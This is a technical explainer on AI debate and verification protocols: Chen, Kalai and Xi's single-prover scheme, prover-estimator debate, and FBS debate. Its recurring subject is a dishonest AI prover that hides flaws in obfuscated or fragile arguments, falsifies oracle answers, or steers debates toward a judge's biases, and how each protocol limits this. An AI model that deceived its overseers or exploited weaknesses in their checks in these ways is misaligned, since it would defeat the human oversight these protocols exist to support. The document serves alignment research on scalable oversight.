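Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, return to computations that one party can carry out in full, and remove the second debater. They object that debate needs two equally capable models with a real incentive to oppose each other, and needs one of them to be truthful. In their protocols, a single prover, which may be dishonest, tries to convince a verifier by answering the verifier's questions.

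Cryptographers can already verify ordinary computations this way, but their main methods fail when the computation includes a black-box oracle. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method of this kind works for every computation that uses an oracle, and look for restricted cases in which one would work.

Their main idea is to separate the human answers from the rest of the work. Once the prover has written down an answer to every question that the program would ask a person, the remaining steps are ordinary computation. Their simplest protocol runs as follows:

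1. The prover runs the whole program and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. The prover sends the verifier a hash of the list. From then on the prover cannot change any entry.
3. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that, with the answers on this list, the program would ask exactly these questions and end with a yes.
4. The verifier picks entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to a person.
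5. The verifier accepts if the proof is valid and the person's answers all match.

For step 3, Chen and colleagues use a 1992 method by the cryptographer Kilian. The prover rewrites the record of its computation in a redundant code, and the verifier reads a few random places in it. One wrong step in an ordinary transcript is easy to miss, but with this code any attempt to pass off a wrong computation leaves errors in a large share of the encoded record, so a few checks are enough.

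The same code cannot protect the human answers, because writing it requires knowing how each step works. The verifier can only sample these answers. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust, meaning its output stays the same even if someone changes a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers.

The verifier checks 2/ε entries on the list. If more than a fraction ε of the entries are false, the chance that every check misses them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%. If no more than a fraction ε are false, the output is correct anyway. For ε = 1%, the verifier checks 200 entries, whether the list has ten thousand or a billion. Repeating the process makes the chance of a mistake as small as needed.

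Nobody in this protocol has to find the flaw, so it does not matter whether the prover knows where it is. The sampling is the same as in Barnes and Christiano, who argue that a judge can trust a large argument if its conclusion fails only when many leaves are false. Chen and colleagues add a way to verify everything between the leaves and the conclusion, so the verifier does not need to trust or follow the prover's reasoning.

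The protocol is secure only against provers that cannot break the hash function. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are secure against a prover with unlimited computing power, but these require more communication. They are also more complicated when later questions depend on earlier answers, because a dishonest prover could work with several slightly different lists and choose between them as the verifier's questions arrive. To prevent this, the prover first sends a checksum for each stage of the questioning, which is a short summary that fits only one of the lists close to the true one. The number of human answers then grows roughly with the number of stages.

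### Is human judgement robust enough?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural condition for tasks that rely on human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that changes when a few of their answers change means little. They add that many tasks may become robust with redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

The first argument is reasonable for averages and other summaries of many judgements. It is weaker for Chen and colleagues' opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right. If one bad passage among 10,000 makes the contract unacceptable, a single changed answer changes the verdict. Then ε must be below 1 in 10,000, and the verifier would have to check more than 20,000 entries, which is more work than reading the whole contract. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human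 answer here, because Bob reads the contract and points to the bad passage.

Redundancy does not solve this, because robustness has to hold for any small set of changes, including the most damaging one. Suppose a verdict depends on getting all of 1,000 questions right. A dishonest prover needs to falsify one entry in 1,000. If three people answer each question and the program takes the majority, the list has 3,000 entries, and falsifying two of them is enough. With 101 people per question, the prover has to falsify 51 entries out of 101,000, which is an even smaller fraction. Majority voting corrects independent errors, as it did in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, but the prover can put all its false answers on the same question.

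Even the caffeine study may be less robust than it looks. Suppose the model makes 5,000 decisions about which studies to include, and ε is 1%. The conclusion would then have to survive any 50 changes to those decisions. If only 60 studies qualify, a dishonest prover could use the 50 changes to remove almost all the studies that found a benefit.

Some tasks probably meet the condition, such as estimating to within a few percentage points what share of a million customer complaints is justified. But a verifier could also estimate this without a proof, by reading a random sample of complaints. The protocol is most useful when the program does a lot of further work with the answers and the result still does not depend on any small group of them. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust and how to turn the intuition about redundancy into a theory. They have not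 yet tested their protocols in experiments.

### An oracle with algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues' other condition allows the result to depend on every answer, but requires the oracle to be a polynomial of low degree. A polynomial is a formula such as 3x² + 2x + 1, and its degree is the highest power of x in it. Two different straight lines, which have degree 1, meet at most once. In general, two different polynomials of degree n have the same value at no more than n points.

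The prover encodes all its questions in one polynomial, G, and all its answers in another, F, and commits to both. Applying the oracle's formula to G gives exactly F if the prover is honest, but if even one answer is false, the result differs from F at almost every point. The verifier picks a random point u, gets G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and uses a single oracle query to check whether the oracle's answer to G(u) is F(u). The prover must also give a cryptographic proof that the program would accept with these questions and answers.

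Suppose the program asks a million questions and the oracle has degree 1,000. A false F can then match at no more than a billion points. If the verifier chooses from 2¹²⁸ points, it has about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of picking one of these. One question to the oracle is therefore enough to catch a single false answer among a million.

G(u) is almost never one of the program's questions. It is a number that mixes all of them together, and the oracle has to give the value of its polynomial at that number, which Chen and colleagues explicitly assume it can do. No person could do this. A rater can say whether a study has a clear flaw, but a random number between two encoded questions does not correspond to any question the rater could read.

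The condition is more plausible for databases, because a standard method turns any table of data into a low-degree polynomial. Someone the verifier trusts would still have to calculate the polynomial's value at a random point, which in general involves every entry in the table. A library could do this for a fixed collection of records, but doing it for human judgement would require knowing in advance how people would answer every possible question. Chen and colleagues describe this protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, and do not claim that human judgement has this structure.

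Under either condition, the prover still has to run the whole program and record every question to the oracle. The protocol also assumes that the verifier knows the program and lacks only the time to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a similar protocol could work when the verifier has no description of the computation. People who train an AI system on a task they do not know how to do are in this situation.

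## The view that only error-tolerant arguments should count: prover-estimator debate

Making Alice write out her whole argument gives up the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that the debaters only expand the parts they disagree about. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in June 2025, goes back to the recursive tree but has Bob estimate how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, instead of finding the flaw in her argument. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong.

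*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who submits new code with all the logic in one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't be sure where they are, and the programmer may not know either. In ordinary recursive debate, the reviewer has to identify a specific bug. In prover-estimator debate, the reviewer can give low probabilities to many claims about the code, and the programmer has to show that the reviewer's doubts are misplaced. To win, the programmer needs to supply good evidence, such as enough tests to show that the code probably works even if no single test proves much.

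The argument for prover-estimator debate is that a debater who cannot locate a mistake can often still estimate how likely one is at each point. If the conclusion survives small errors in the subclaims, these estimates are enough to decide the debate. If it does not, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) argue in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that people should distrust the argument anyway, because it needs many imprecise judgements to be almost exactly right. They point out that researchers doing a meta-analysis usually leave out each study in turn to see how much the overall result changes.

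### One round of the debate

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice first answers the original question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A computer then randomly draws yes or no, with Bob's probability as the chance of yes. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she receives a very small reward.

Each round then starts with one claim and Bob's probability for it, p:

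1. Alice says whether p is too low, too high or about right.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims. A rule fixed in advance says how their answers combine, for example that all of them must be true, or most of them.
3. Bob gives a probability that the first subclaim is true, and the computer draws "true" or "false" with that probability. Bob sees the result before he gives his estimate for the second subclaim, and so on.
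4. A program applies the rule to the drawn answers, which makes the claim come out true or false.
5. Alice gains or loses points depending on the result, and Bob gets the opposite.
6. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round. Bob's probability for it becomes the new p.

Alice's reward in step 5 is

stake × a × (v − p),

where a is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The value v is 1 if the claim came out true and 0 if it came out false.

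Suppose Bob gave the claim a 60% chance, but his estimates for the subclaims imply 90%. If Alice said "too low", she gains 40% of the stake nine times out of ten and loses 60% of it otherwise. On average she gains 30%, which is the gap between Bob's two estimates. If she said "too high", she loses 30% on average.

These rewards only test whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other, while the judge's answer at the end tests whether they are right. When the debate reaches a leaf, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate, like the copies in cross-examination, fills in the part of the argument that the leaf refers to. The judge says whether it is correct, and this answer replaces v.

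In Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 description, the judge also checks whether Bob's estimates are consistent in each round. A program does this in the formal protocol, so the judge only has to rule on the leaf.

### What makes an argument stable

An argument is stable if small errors in the estimates for the subclaims make little difference to the probability of the conclusion. Let tᵢ be the correct probability of subclaim i, given the answers to the earlier subclaims, and let bᵢ be Bob's estimate. The argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if, whenever |tᵢ − bᵢ| < ε for every subclaim and every possible series of earlier answers,

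|P(claim is true, using t) − P(claim is true, using b)| < ρε.

The completeness theorem requires ρ = ½. For ε = 0.1, this means that errors of up to 10 percentage points in all the subclaims must change the probability of the conclusion by less than 5 points.

Suppose a claim has nine subclaims, all of them true, and Bob gives each a 90% chance whatever the earlier draws were. If the claim needs all nine to be true, his estimates give it a probability of 0.9⁹, or 39%, which is 61 percentage points too low. If it needs only a majority, the same estimates give it more than 99.9%, so only the majority argument is stable.

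The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and are co-authors of the July 2026 version. According to that version's introduction, the corrected definition limits errors in each subclaim's marginal probability, its overall probability before any draws. The original definition limited errors in conditional probabilities, the estimates Bob gives after seeing the earlier draws.

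The difference matters when Bob's doubts about the subclaims are linked. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that all nine subclaims are false and a 90% chance that all nine are true. The marginal probability of each is still 90%, but the majority now fails 10% of the time instead of less than 0.1%. In nine runs out of ten, Alice sees him give 90% for the first subclaim and 100% for the other eight, so she has only one small error to dispute. The original definition does not cover this case because it assumes that Bob's errors are small after every series of draws, and after a first draw of "false" his other eight estimates would be completely wrong.

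The formal definition and the completeness theorem in the July 2026 version still use conditional probabilities and ρ = ½. If the definition used marginal probabilities, ρ could not be below 1 for any conclusion that depends on its subclaims, because Bob can always link his doubts in this way. The exact completeness figures should therefore be treated with caution. The general approach should still work with a larger ρ. If Bob is wrong about a claim, he must either contradict himself or be wrong about some subclaim by at least 1/ρ times as much, and larger stakes in later rounds can make up for the smaller error. Li and colleagues treat stability as equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity, a measure of how easily a few hidden errors can flip a conclusion.

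### How an honest prover wins

The stakes rise from round to round so that Bob cannot profit from lying early and telling the truth later. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = ½, each stake is 80 times the one before. For a debate in which Alice splits a claim twice, the stakes are:

| Stage | Stake |
|---|---|
| Opening draw | 1/512,000 |
| First split | 1/6,400 |
| Second split | 1/80 |
| Judge's answer | 1 |

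Suppose the original claim is true, but Bob gives it a 20% chance. Alice says this is too low and splits the claim. If Bob gives accurate estimates for the subclaims, they imply a probability close to 100%, and Alice gains about 80% of the stake.

Bob can avoid this by giving estimates that also imply 20%. But because the argument is stable, at least one of those estimates must then be wrong by 10 points or more. Alice picks the estimate furthest from the truth, and Bob faces the same choice again with a stake 80 times larger. If he keeps lying until the end, the judge's answer shows that his last estimate was wrong by at least 10 points, and Alice gains at least 0.1.

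Bob may be able to make Alice lose points in the earlier rounds, but the stakes in those rounds add up to only about 0.013. If he returns to the truth before the end, she gains on average at least 5% of the stake in that round, and all the stakes before it add up to about 1.3% of that stake, so she comes out ahead in both cases.

As in ordinary recursive debate, Alice must know the correct answer to every subclaim. Irving explained why the theorem needs this condition in a comment on the 2025 post. With some algebra, one can rewrite a problem so that the answer always has plenty of independent evidence, which makes the argument stable, but this does not help if Alice cannot answer the new subclaims.

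### How Bob can give good odds without finding the flaw

If Alice defends a false claim, Bob must give estimates that she cannot exploit. He can do this without knowing which subclaims are false, as long as Alice cannot predict where his estimates are wrong. In the RSA debate, if Bob gives equally likely ranges the same small chance of containing the prime factor, Alice cannot pick out a range where his estimate is too high or too low.

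The proof uses a property called indistinguishability. Imagine that Alice has a set of tests she can run on the answers to the subclaims. Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth if every test gives nearly the same average result on the true answers as on answers drawn from his estimates. The difference must be smaller than some small number δ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Bob can reach this point through a series of corrections:

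1. Bob starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely.
2. If one of Alice's tests shows a difference of δ or more, he adjusts his estimates in the direction the test indicates. For example, if he gives a 50% chance to a group of subclaims that Alice can recognise, and 70% of them are true, he raises his estimates for that group.
3. He repeats this until none of Alice's tests shows a difference that large.

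The proof uses a standard result about gradient descent, a method of improving estimates in small steps, to show that the number of corrections for q subclaims is at most proportional to 2^q/δ². To make his estimates in a debate, Bob applies the finished list of corrections, using Alice's strategy to work out each one. His work is therefore a multiple of hers, even if finding the flaw would take either of them exponential time.

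Alice's choice of a subclaim and a direction counts as one of the tests, so Bob has already corrected any pattern that would let her regularly pick subclaims he had estimated too low. After these corrections, her average gain per round is less than 2δ.

Nobody can carry out these corrections, because each requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a good strategy of limited size exists, but developers would still have to find one through training. Jacob Pfau raised this in a comment on the 2025 post and asked Barnes whether she thought the result was too weak to matter in practice. The rewards give Bob some information about his errors, so training might find a good strategy, but the theorem does not bound how long that would take.

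Bob also needs access to whatever Alice knows. Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters can use the same rules of thumb, as two copies of one model could. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given, she should not be able to hide a flaw from him. Irving acknowledged that this would fail if Alice were a stronger or very different model, because she could then make arguments Bob couldn't defend against.

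Bias in the judge's answers can also make Bob lose. In another comment, Charlie Steiner imagined that people always rate negatively worded claims as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to dispute, so she can steer the debate towards claims that trigger this bias. If Bob predicts the biased answers, his estimates may contradict each other, and if he keeps them consistent, the judge may disagree with him at the end. Irving called systematic bias a big issue. It can produce a wrong answer even if people check every leaf of the tree, so a better way of choosing a path through the tree is not enough to remove it.

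### The theorems and their costs

Let n be the length of the question, and suppose that an argument written out in full for people to check would have about nᶜ steps. Alice splits each claim into q subclaims, and there are d levels of splitting. The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness:** Suppose that for nearly all questions there is a stable argument, and that Alice can answer every subclaim in it. If she is honest, then on nearly all questions her expected payoff is at least (1 − ε)/n, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
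- **Soundness:** For every strategy Alice could use, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff to at most s/n + η, where s is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that can be as small as developers like. The size of the circuit Bob needs is proportional to q × 2^(2q) × n × d²/η², and each step of it may call on Alice's strategy.

A second theorem combines these results. It assumes that the conditions for completeness hold on almost every question and that the players are in equilibrium, meaning neither can do noticeably better. Alice then answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly, which is more than 96% for ε = 1%. An honest Alice would earn at least 0.99/n. If she answered only 80% of the questions correctly, Bob could hold her to about 0.8/n, so she would do better to be honest.

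Stability also reduces the number of debates needed to catch a mistake. If Bob picked subclaims at random in ordinary recursive debate, developers would need about nᶜ debates to see him find a single flaw. In prover-estimator debate, errors smaller than ε can't change the outcome much, so the search effectively covers only about n possibilities. For n = 1,000 and c = 4, developers would see a useful difference in rewards after about a thousand debates instead of a trillion.

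However, each debate takes a lot of computation. The differences in payoff are about 1/n, so η has to be about ε/n, and the size of Bob's circuit therefore grows roughly as n³. This improves on the nᶜ steps of the full argument only if c is greater than about 3.

The factor 2^(2q) is a bigger obstacle. It appears because Bob's strategy in the proof assigns a probability to every combination of answers to the q subclaims. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. The theorem treats q as a constant because it does not grow with n, but q is proportional to c × (8/ε)ᶜ. For ε = 0.1 and c = 4, with a proportionality constant of 1, q is about 164 million, and 2^(2q) has almost 100 million digits, so no one could build a circuit that large. A trained model might make good estimates without considering every combination, but experiments would have to show this.

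### One false subclaim among 10,000

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument by splitting a false claim into 10,000 subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One subclaim is false, but neither debater knows which, so in ordinary recursive debate Bob has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob says that the original claim is certainly false and gives each of the 10,000 subclaims a 99.99% chance of being true overall. These estimates are consistent because Bob can take earlier draws into account. He lowers his estimates as long as every draw is "true", and after the first "false" he gives all the remaining subclaims a 100% chance. Exactly one subclaim then comes out false in every run, which fits his estimate that the original claim is false. If the draws were independent, all 10,000 would come out true 37% of the time, and his estimates would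 conflict.

Alice must now choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. To keep the arithmetic simple, this calculation ignores how his estimates change after earlier draws. If she says "too low", she is right 9,999 times out of 10,000 but gains only 0.01% of the stake each time. In the remaining case she loses 99.99% of the stake, which cancels her gains. If she says "too high", her gains and losses are reversed and also average zero. She can do better only if she knows something about where the flaw is.

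Alice can split the chosen subclaim into 10,000 smaller ones and hide any error in the same way. Bob's doubt about each new subclaim is then about 1 in 100 million, and Alice still has no way to make money from it.

An honest Alice can run into the same difficulty. Suppose all 10,000 subclaims are true and she knows it, but Bob gives the same estimates as before. She says "too low" in every round and is always right. But Bob's estimates are consistent with each other, so she earns nothing on average until the judge answers, and by then his estimate is wrong by only about 1 in 100 million. The table compares her average payoff in a debate with two splits and the stakes given earlier:

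| Alice's claim | Her argument | Average payoff when Bob plays well |
|---|---|---|
| True | Stable | At least 1 in 570,000 |
| True | Needs every subclaim | About 1 in 100 million |
| False | Needs every subclaim, and one is false | About zero |

Alice's honest but fragile argument earns less than a hundredth of what a stable one would. It earns slightly more than the dishonest argument, but developers would need roughly 100 million debates to detect the difference, about as many as the tree has leaves. The protocol therefore rejects both arguments.

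Obfuscated arguments made the earlier protocols unsound, because a dishonest Alice could win with an argument that Bob was unable to refute. Prover-estimator debate is instead incomplete, because an honest Alice may lose if all her arguments are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety. If a question has no stable argument, developers lose a useful training signal, but they do not reward Alice for a wrong answer.

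Alice needs only one stable argument for each claim. If several arguments are available, training should teach her to use a stable one, because the others give her a lower payoff. Developers can compare her average payoff with the threshold in the theorem to see whether training has worked. A low payoff could mean that she is being dishonest or has not found a stable argument, and in either case developers should not rely on her answers.

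Barnes commented on the 2025 post that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Prover-estimator debate improves on this by accepting arguments that are stable. The size of the improvement depends on how many questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports each human judgement in the argument, but leave open how often real questions meet this condition.

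### A guarantee on average, with Alice moving first

The soundness theorem limits Alice's average payoff over many questions, but it does not guarantee that the judge can tell who is right on any particular question. With ε = 1%, she could be wrong on almost 4% of questions, and the theorem cannot be used to identify which ones. Bob's estimates can also be right on average but wrong in individual cases. If he gives 1,000 subclaims a 90% chance each and 900 are true, his estimates are well calibrated, but he has given 100 false subclaims a high probability.

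The average is over a particular distribution of questions. If developers train on routine software changes and then use the model to review security-critical code, the theorem does not apply to the new questions. Even within the training distribution, the errors could be concentrated in a rare but important kind of question.

The guarantee also depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies. For every strategy Alice might choose, Bob has one that keeps her payoff low, but he may need a different one for each of hers. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors every move has a winning reply, but no move beats all the others.

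Game theorists call the solution to a game of this kind a Stackelberg equilibrium. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, chooses the best response to it. Alice has to be the leader because the proof builds Bob's strategy from calls to hers, so hers must be fixed first. Going first does not hurt an honest Alice who has a stable argument, because her strategy works against every Bob.

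In training, however, both debaters keep changing. Bob may learn to give good estimates for the arguments Alice makes now, then do badly when she finds a new way to split claims. Developers would need to keep his strategy close to the best response as hers changes. Brown-Cohen and Irving recommend that experiments aim for an equilibrium with Alice as leader, but they think the exact protocol may be too restrictive for a working training method.

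Li and colleagues think this kind of equilibrium is much harder to train for than one in which each player has a single strategy that works against every opponent. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed a guarantee on average was the best they could hope for. By October, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, had a protocol that covers every individual question and makes honesty the best strategy against any opponent, provided that Alice's arguments are not too sensitive to errors.

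## Penalising sensitive arguments, and the proven limit of doing so

In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs estimates that Alice cannot exploit, and the right estimates depend on her strategy. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a protocol in which Bob makes no estimates. He checks how Alice's conclusion depends on her answers to the subclaims. If a few wrong answers could overturn it too easily, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

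The protocol is called FBS debate, after fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily hidden errors can flip a conclusion. This sensitivity is written ρ, but it is different from the ρ that had to be ½ in the definition of stability.

### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining answers, a number of levels and a limit on ρ. The debate then goes as follows:

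1. Alice answers the original question yes or no.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true. The rule, applied to her answers, has to produce the conclusion she is defending. If it doesn't, she loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ for her answers. If it is above the limit, she loses.
4. If it is within the limit, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with Alice's answer to that subclaim.
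5. At a leaf, the judge answers the question. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that does social science research. The rule for judging a claim might be that it is true if most published papers in the area support it, with one subclaim for each paper. The rule must give the right conclusion whenever the answers to the subclaims are right, and people must be able to confirm this easily. The theorems assume such a rule, so they don't guarantee a right conclusion when most of the papers are wrong.

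### Measuring sensitivity

Suppose Alice concludes that most of 99 papers support the claim, because she counts 66 that do and 33 that do not. A majority is 50, so her conclusion is wrong only if at least 17 of the 66 papers do not support the claim. Mathematicians call a set of answers a sensitive block if reversing all of them changes the conclusion, so any 17 of her 66 "yes" answers form a sensitive block.

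Fractional block sensitivity can be understood as a game of hide-and-seek. Alice draws a sensitive block at random, with probabilities she chooses, and gives wrong answers to every subclaim in it. She tries to make each subclaim wrong as rarely as possible. Bob draws one subclaim at random, also with probabilities he chooses, and tries to hit Alice's block whichever one she drew. When both play optimally, Bob hits the block with probability 1/ρ.

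Alice's side of the game gives the definition. Assign each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that for every subclaim the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. Then ρ is the largest total weight that anyone can assign:

ρ = max Σ w_B, where Σ w_B over the blocks containing i is at most 1 for every subclaim i.

This is a linear program, a problem of making a sum as large or as small as possible under constraints that are also sums. Every linear program has a partner, its dual, and here the dual is Bob's side of the game. Assign each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights inside every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest total weight that meets this condition:

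ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ over the subclaims in B is at least 1 for every sensitive block B.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two programs as packing the blocks and hitting them, and explains that they have equal values because they are duals. "Fractional" refers to the weights. If every w_B had to be 0 or 1, the total would be the ordinary block sensitivity, as *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) points out. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) defines block sensitivity as the largest number of sensitive blocks that do not overlap. In the example it is 3, because three blocks of 17 fit into 66 answers and four do not.

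An optimal solution to Bob's program for the 99 papers gives each of the 66 supporting papers a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of 0. Any block that overturns the majority contains at least 17 of the 66, so its weights add up to at least 1. The total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9. Spreading Alice's weights evenly over all the blocks of exactly 17 supporting papers gives the same total, so neither side can do better, and ρ is 66/17.

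Bob divides each weight by the total to get his probabilities, so he picks each of the 66 papers with probability 1/66 and never picks any of the other 33. Alice already says those 33 do not support the claim, and if she is wrong about one of them, her conclusion only gets stronger.

### Why a wide margin does not help a dishonest Alice

Bob calculates ρ from Alice's answers, which may be false, so she can make her argument look more robust than it is. She has to pay for this with more false answers. Suppose only 49 of the 99 papers support the claim, and Alice says that a majority do:

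| Papers that Alice says support the claim | False answers she needs | ρ | Chance that Bob picks a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

If the limit on ρ is 4, Alice loses at once in the first two rows. In the other two she passes the check, but Bob has a good chance of picking a false answer.

Alice can hide a flaw much more easily in a conjunction, which holds only if every part does. Suppose she claims that all 99 clauses of a contract are fair. A single unfair clause would make this false, so each clause is a sensitive block on its own and needs a weight of 1. ρ is therefore 99, and if only one clause is unfair, Bob picks it with probability 1/99.

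The opposite claim is easy to defend. If Alice says that the contract is unfair because of clause 12 and that the other clauses are fine, only a mistake about clause 12 can overturn her conclusion. Here ρ is 1, and Bob only needs to check clause 12. An argument that points to a flaw therefore takes almost no work to check, while one that claims there is no flaw anywhere takes as much as possible.

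Most arguments mix the two kinds of support. Suppose a claim holds only if the database of papers is genuine and most of the 99 papers support the claim. The subclaim about the database gets a weight of 1, and the 66 supporting papers get 1/17 each, so ρ is 83/17, or about 4.9. Bob questions the database in 17 of 83 debates, about 20%. If he picked evenly among the 100 subclaims, he would question it in 1%. Each further subclaim that the conclusion needs adds 1 to ρ.

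The calculation is easy in these examples because most of the subclaims play the same role. In general, Bob's program has one constraint for every sensitive block. Since 99 subclaims can form up to 2⁹⁹ − 1 blocks, he would need a shortcut for a complicated rule.

### Why a wrong answer gets caught

The proof that Bob catches a wrong answer follows the debate down one level at a time. Suppose Alice is defending a wrong claim and has passed both checks:

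1. At least one of her answers to the subclaims is wrong, because the agreed rule would turn a fully correct list into the correct conclusion.
2. Reversing all her wrong answers produces the correct list, and with it the opposite conclusion. Her wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block.
3. Bob's weights on any sensitive block add up to at least 1, and all his weights together add up to at most the limit, ρ. He picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.
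4. If he does, Alice is again defending a wrong claim, one level further down.

After d levels, the chance that she is still defending a wrong claim, or has already lost by failing a check, is at least 1/ρᵈ. If she is still defending a wrong claim at the leaf, the judge's answer contradicts hers and she loses.

Bob never learns which of Alice's answers were wrong. Li and colleagues emphasise that he only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to pick subclaims that matter to the outcome. In the 2018 version of debate, by contrast, he had to work out which subclaim was false.

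A short program with a random number generator could play Bob's part. FBS debate therefore follows Barnes and Christiano's view that judges should trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it. It uses the best probabilities for that search and rejects arguments for which even those are too low.

An honest Alice is certain to win if she has an argument tree that stays within the limit, because all her answers are correct whichever subclaims Bob picks. With 99 subclaims at each of five levels, she gives 495 answers in a debate. As in the earlier protocols, she must be able to answer any subclaim in the tree that Bob might reach.

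### A guarantee for every question

Brown-Cohen and colleagues could limit a dishonest prover's payoff only on average. The 1/ρᵈ bound, by contrast, applies to each wrong answer separately, because the only randomness is in Bob's picks. It therefore still holds if the questions change after training or if Alice lies only on one rare kind of question.

Neither debater has to commit to a strategy before the other. Bob's procedure is the same whatever Alice's strategy is. If Alice has a suitable argument, she wins every debate by being honest, and no strategy can do better. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, which in game theory means it is the best choice whatever the opponent does.

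The word is somewhat loose for Bob. If he knew where the flaw was, he would do better to go straight to it than to pick at random. His procedure guarantees him a minimum chance of winning, whatever Alice does.

That minimum can be very small in a single debate. With five levels and ρ at 66/17, ρ⁵ is about 882, so a wrong answer may survive 881 debates out of 882. The protocol becomes useful when developers repeat the debate and reject the answer if Alice loses even once. An honest Alice never loses, so this rule never rejects her answer. Catching a dishonest Alice takes 612 debates for a better than even chance and 2,641 for a 95% chance.

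The repetitions matter most on questions for which Alice has no argument within the limit. If she admits this, she loses at once, while a robust-looking argument for either answer will probably survive a few debates. If developers ran too few debates, training would reward her for making up such an argument.

### A judge who makes mistakes

Rejecting an answer after a single loss only makes sense if the judge is never wrong, as the theorems assume. Suppose the judge gets 1% of leaf questions wrong at random. Over 2,641 debates, an honest Alice would lose about 26, so the rule would almost always reject her answer. A dishonest Alice might lose only about three more.

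If five people answer each leaf question and the majority decides, an honest Alice has a 2.6% chance of losing even one of the 2,641 debates. Using five people raises the number of human answers to about 13,200. As in amplification, voting helps only with mistakes that people make independently.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give a more general reason to worry about errors. They point out that training may never find a winning honest strategy, even if one exists. In their model, the debaters do not know in advance how the judge decides. They have to learn from the verdicts in a series of debates, and they never see the correct answer.

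A system trained on ordinary labelled examples can eventually reach an error rate of about the rate of wrong labels. Lechner and colleagues prove that this is not always true in debate. They construct problems on which a learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge is wrong in k debates. With d = 10 and k = 100, that is at least on the order of 1,000 mistakes.

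They also construct cases in which two opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although two cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Their results do not concern FBS debate in particular, but they show that the existence of a dominant strategy in theory does not determine what a pair of models will learn.

### What sensitivity costs

The table shows how the number of debates depends on the kind of argument Alice uses, assuming she uses the same kind at each of five levels. With 99 subclaims at each split, the full tree has 99⁵ leaves, or about 9.5 billion.

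| Argument at every level | ρ | ρ⁵ | Debates for a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, all 99 claimed true | 1.98 | 30 | 90 |
| Majority of 99, 66 claimed true | 3.88 | 882 | 2,641 |
| The same, plus one indispensable subclaim | 4.88 | 2,774 | about 8,300 |
| Majority of 99, 50 claimed true | 50 | 312.5 million | about 936 million |
| All 99 needed | 99 | 9.5 billion | about 28 billion |

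Each debate ends with one question to the judge, so in the second row 2,641 human answers are enough for a tree of 9.5 billion leaves. Most of this reduction comes from the majority rule. To overturn such an argument, Alice has to give false answers to at least 17 of the 99 subclaims at every level, so about 20,000 debates would be enough even if Bob picked among all 99 with equal probability. Using the calculated probabilities instead reduces the number of debates by a factor of nearly eight.

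There is no saving for the conjunction, because reading the whole tree once would take fewer answers than the 28 billion in the last row. There is also none for Barnes and colleagues' trees with two subclaims per claim, where ρ is 2 and ρᵈ equals the number of leaves.

A single conjunctive level also makes an otherwise robust argument much more sensitive, because the sensitivities of the levels multiply. Four levels of two-thirds majorities and one level at which all 99 subclaims must hold give a sensitivity of 227 × 99, or about 22,500, compared with 882 if all five levels were two-thirds majorities.

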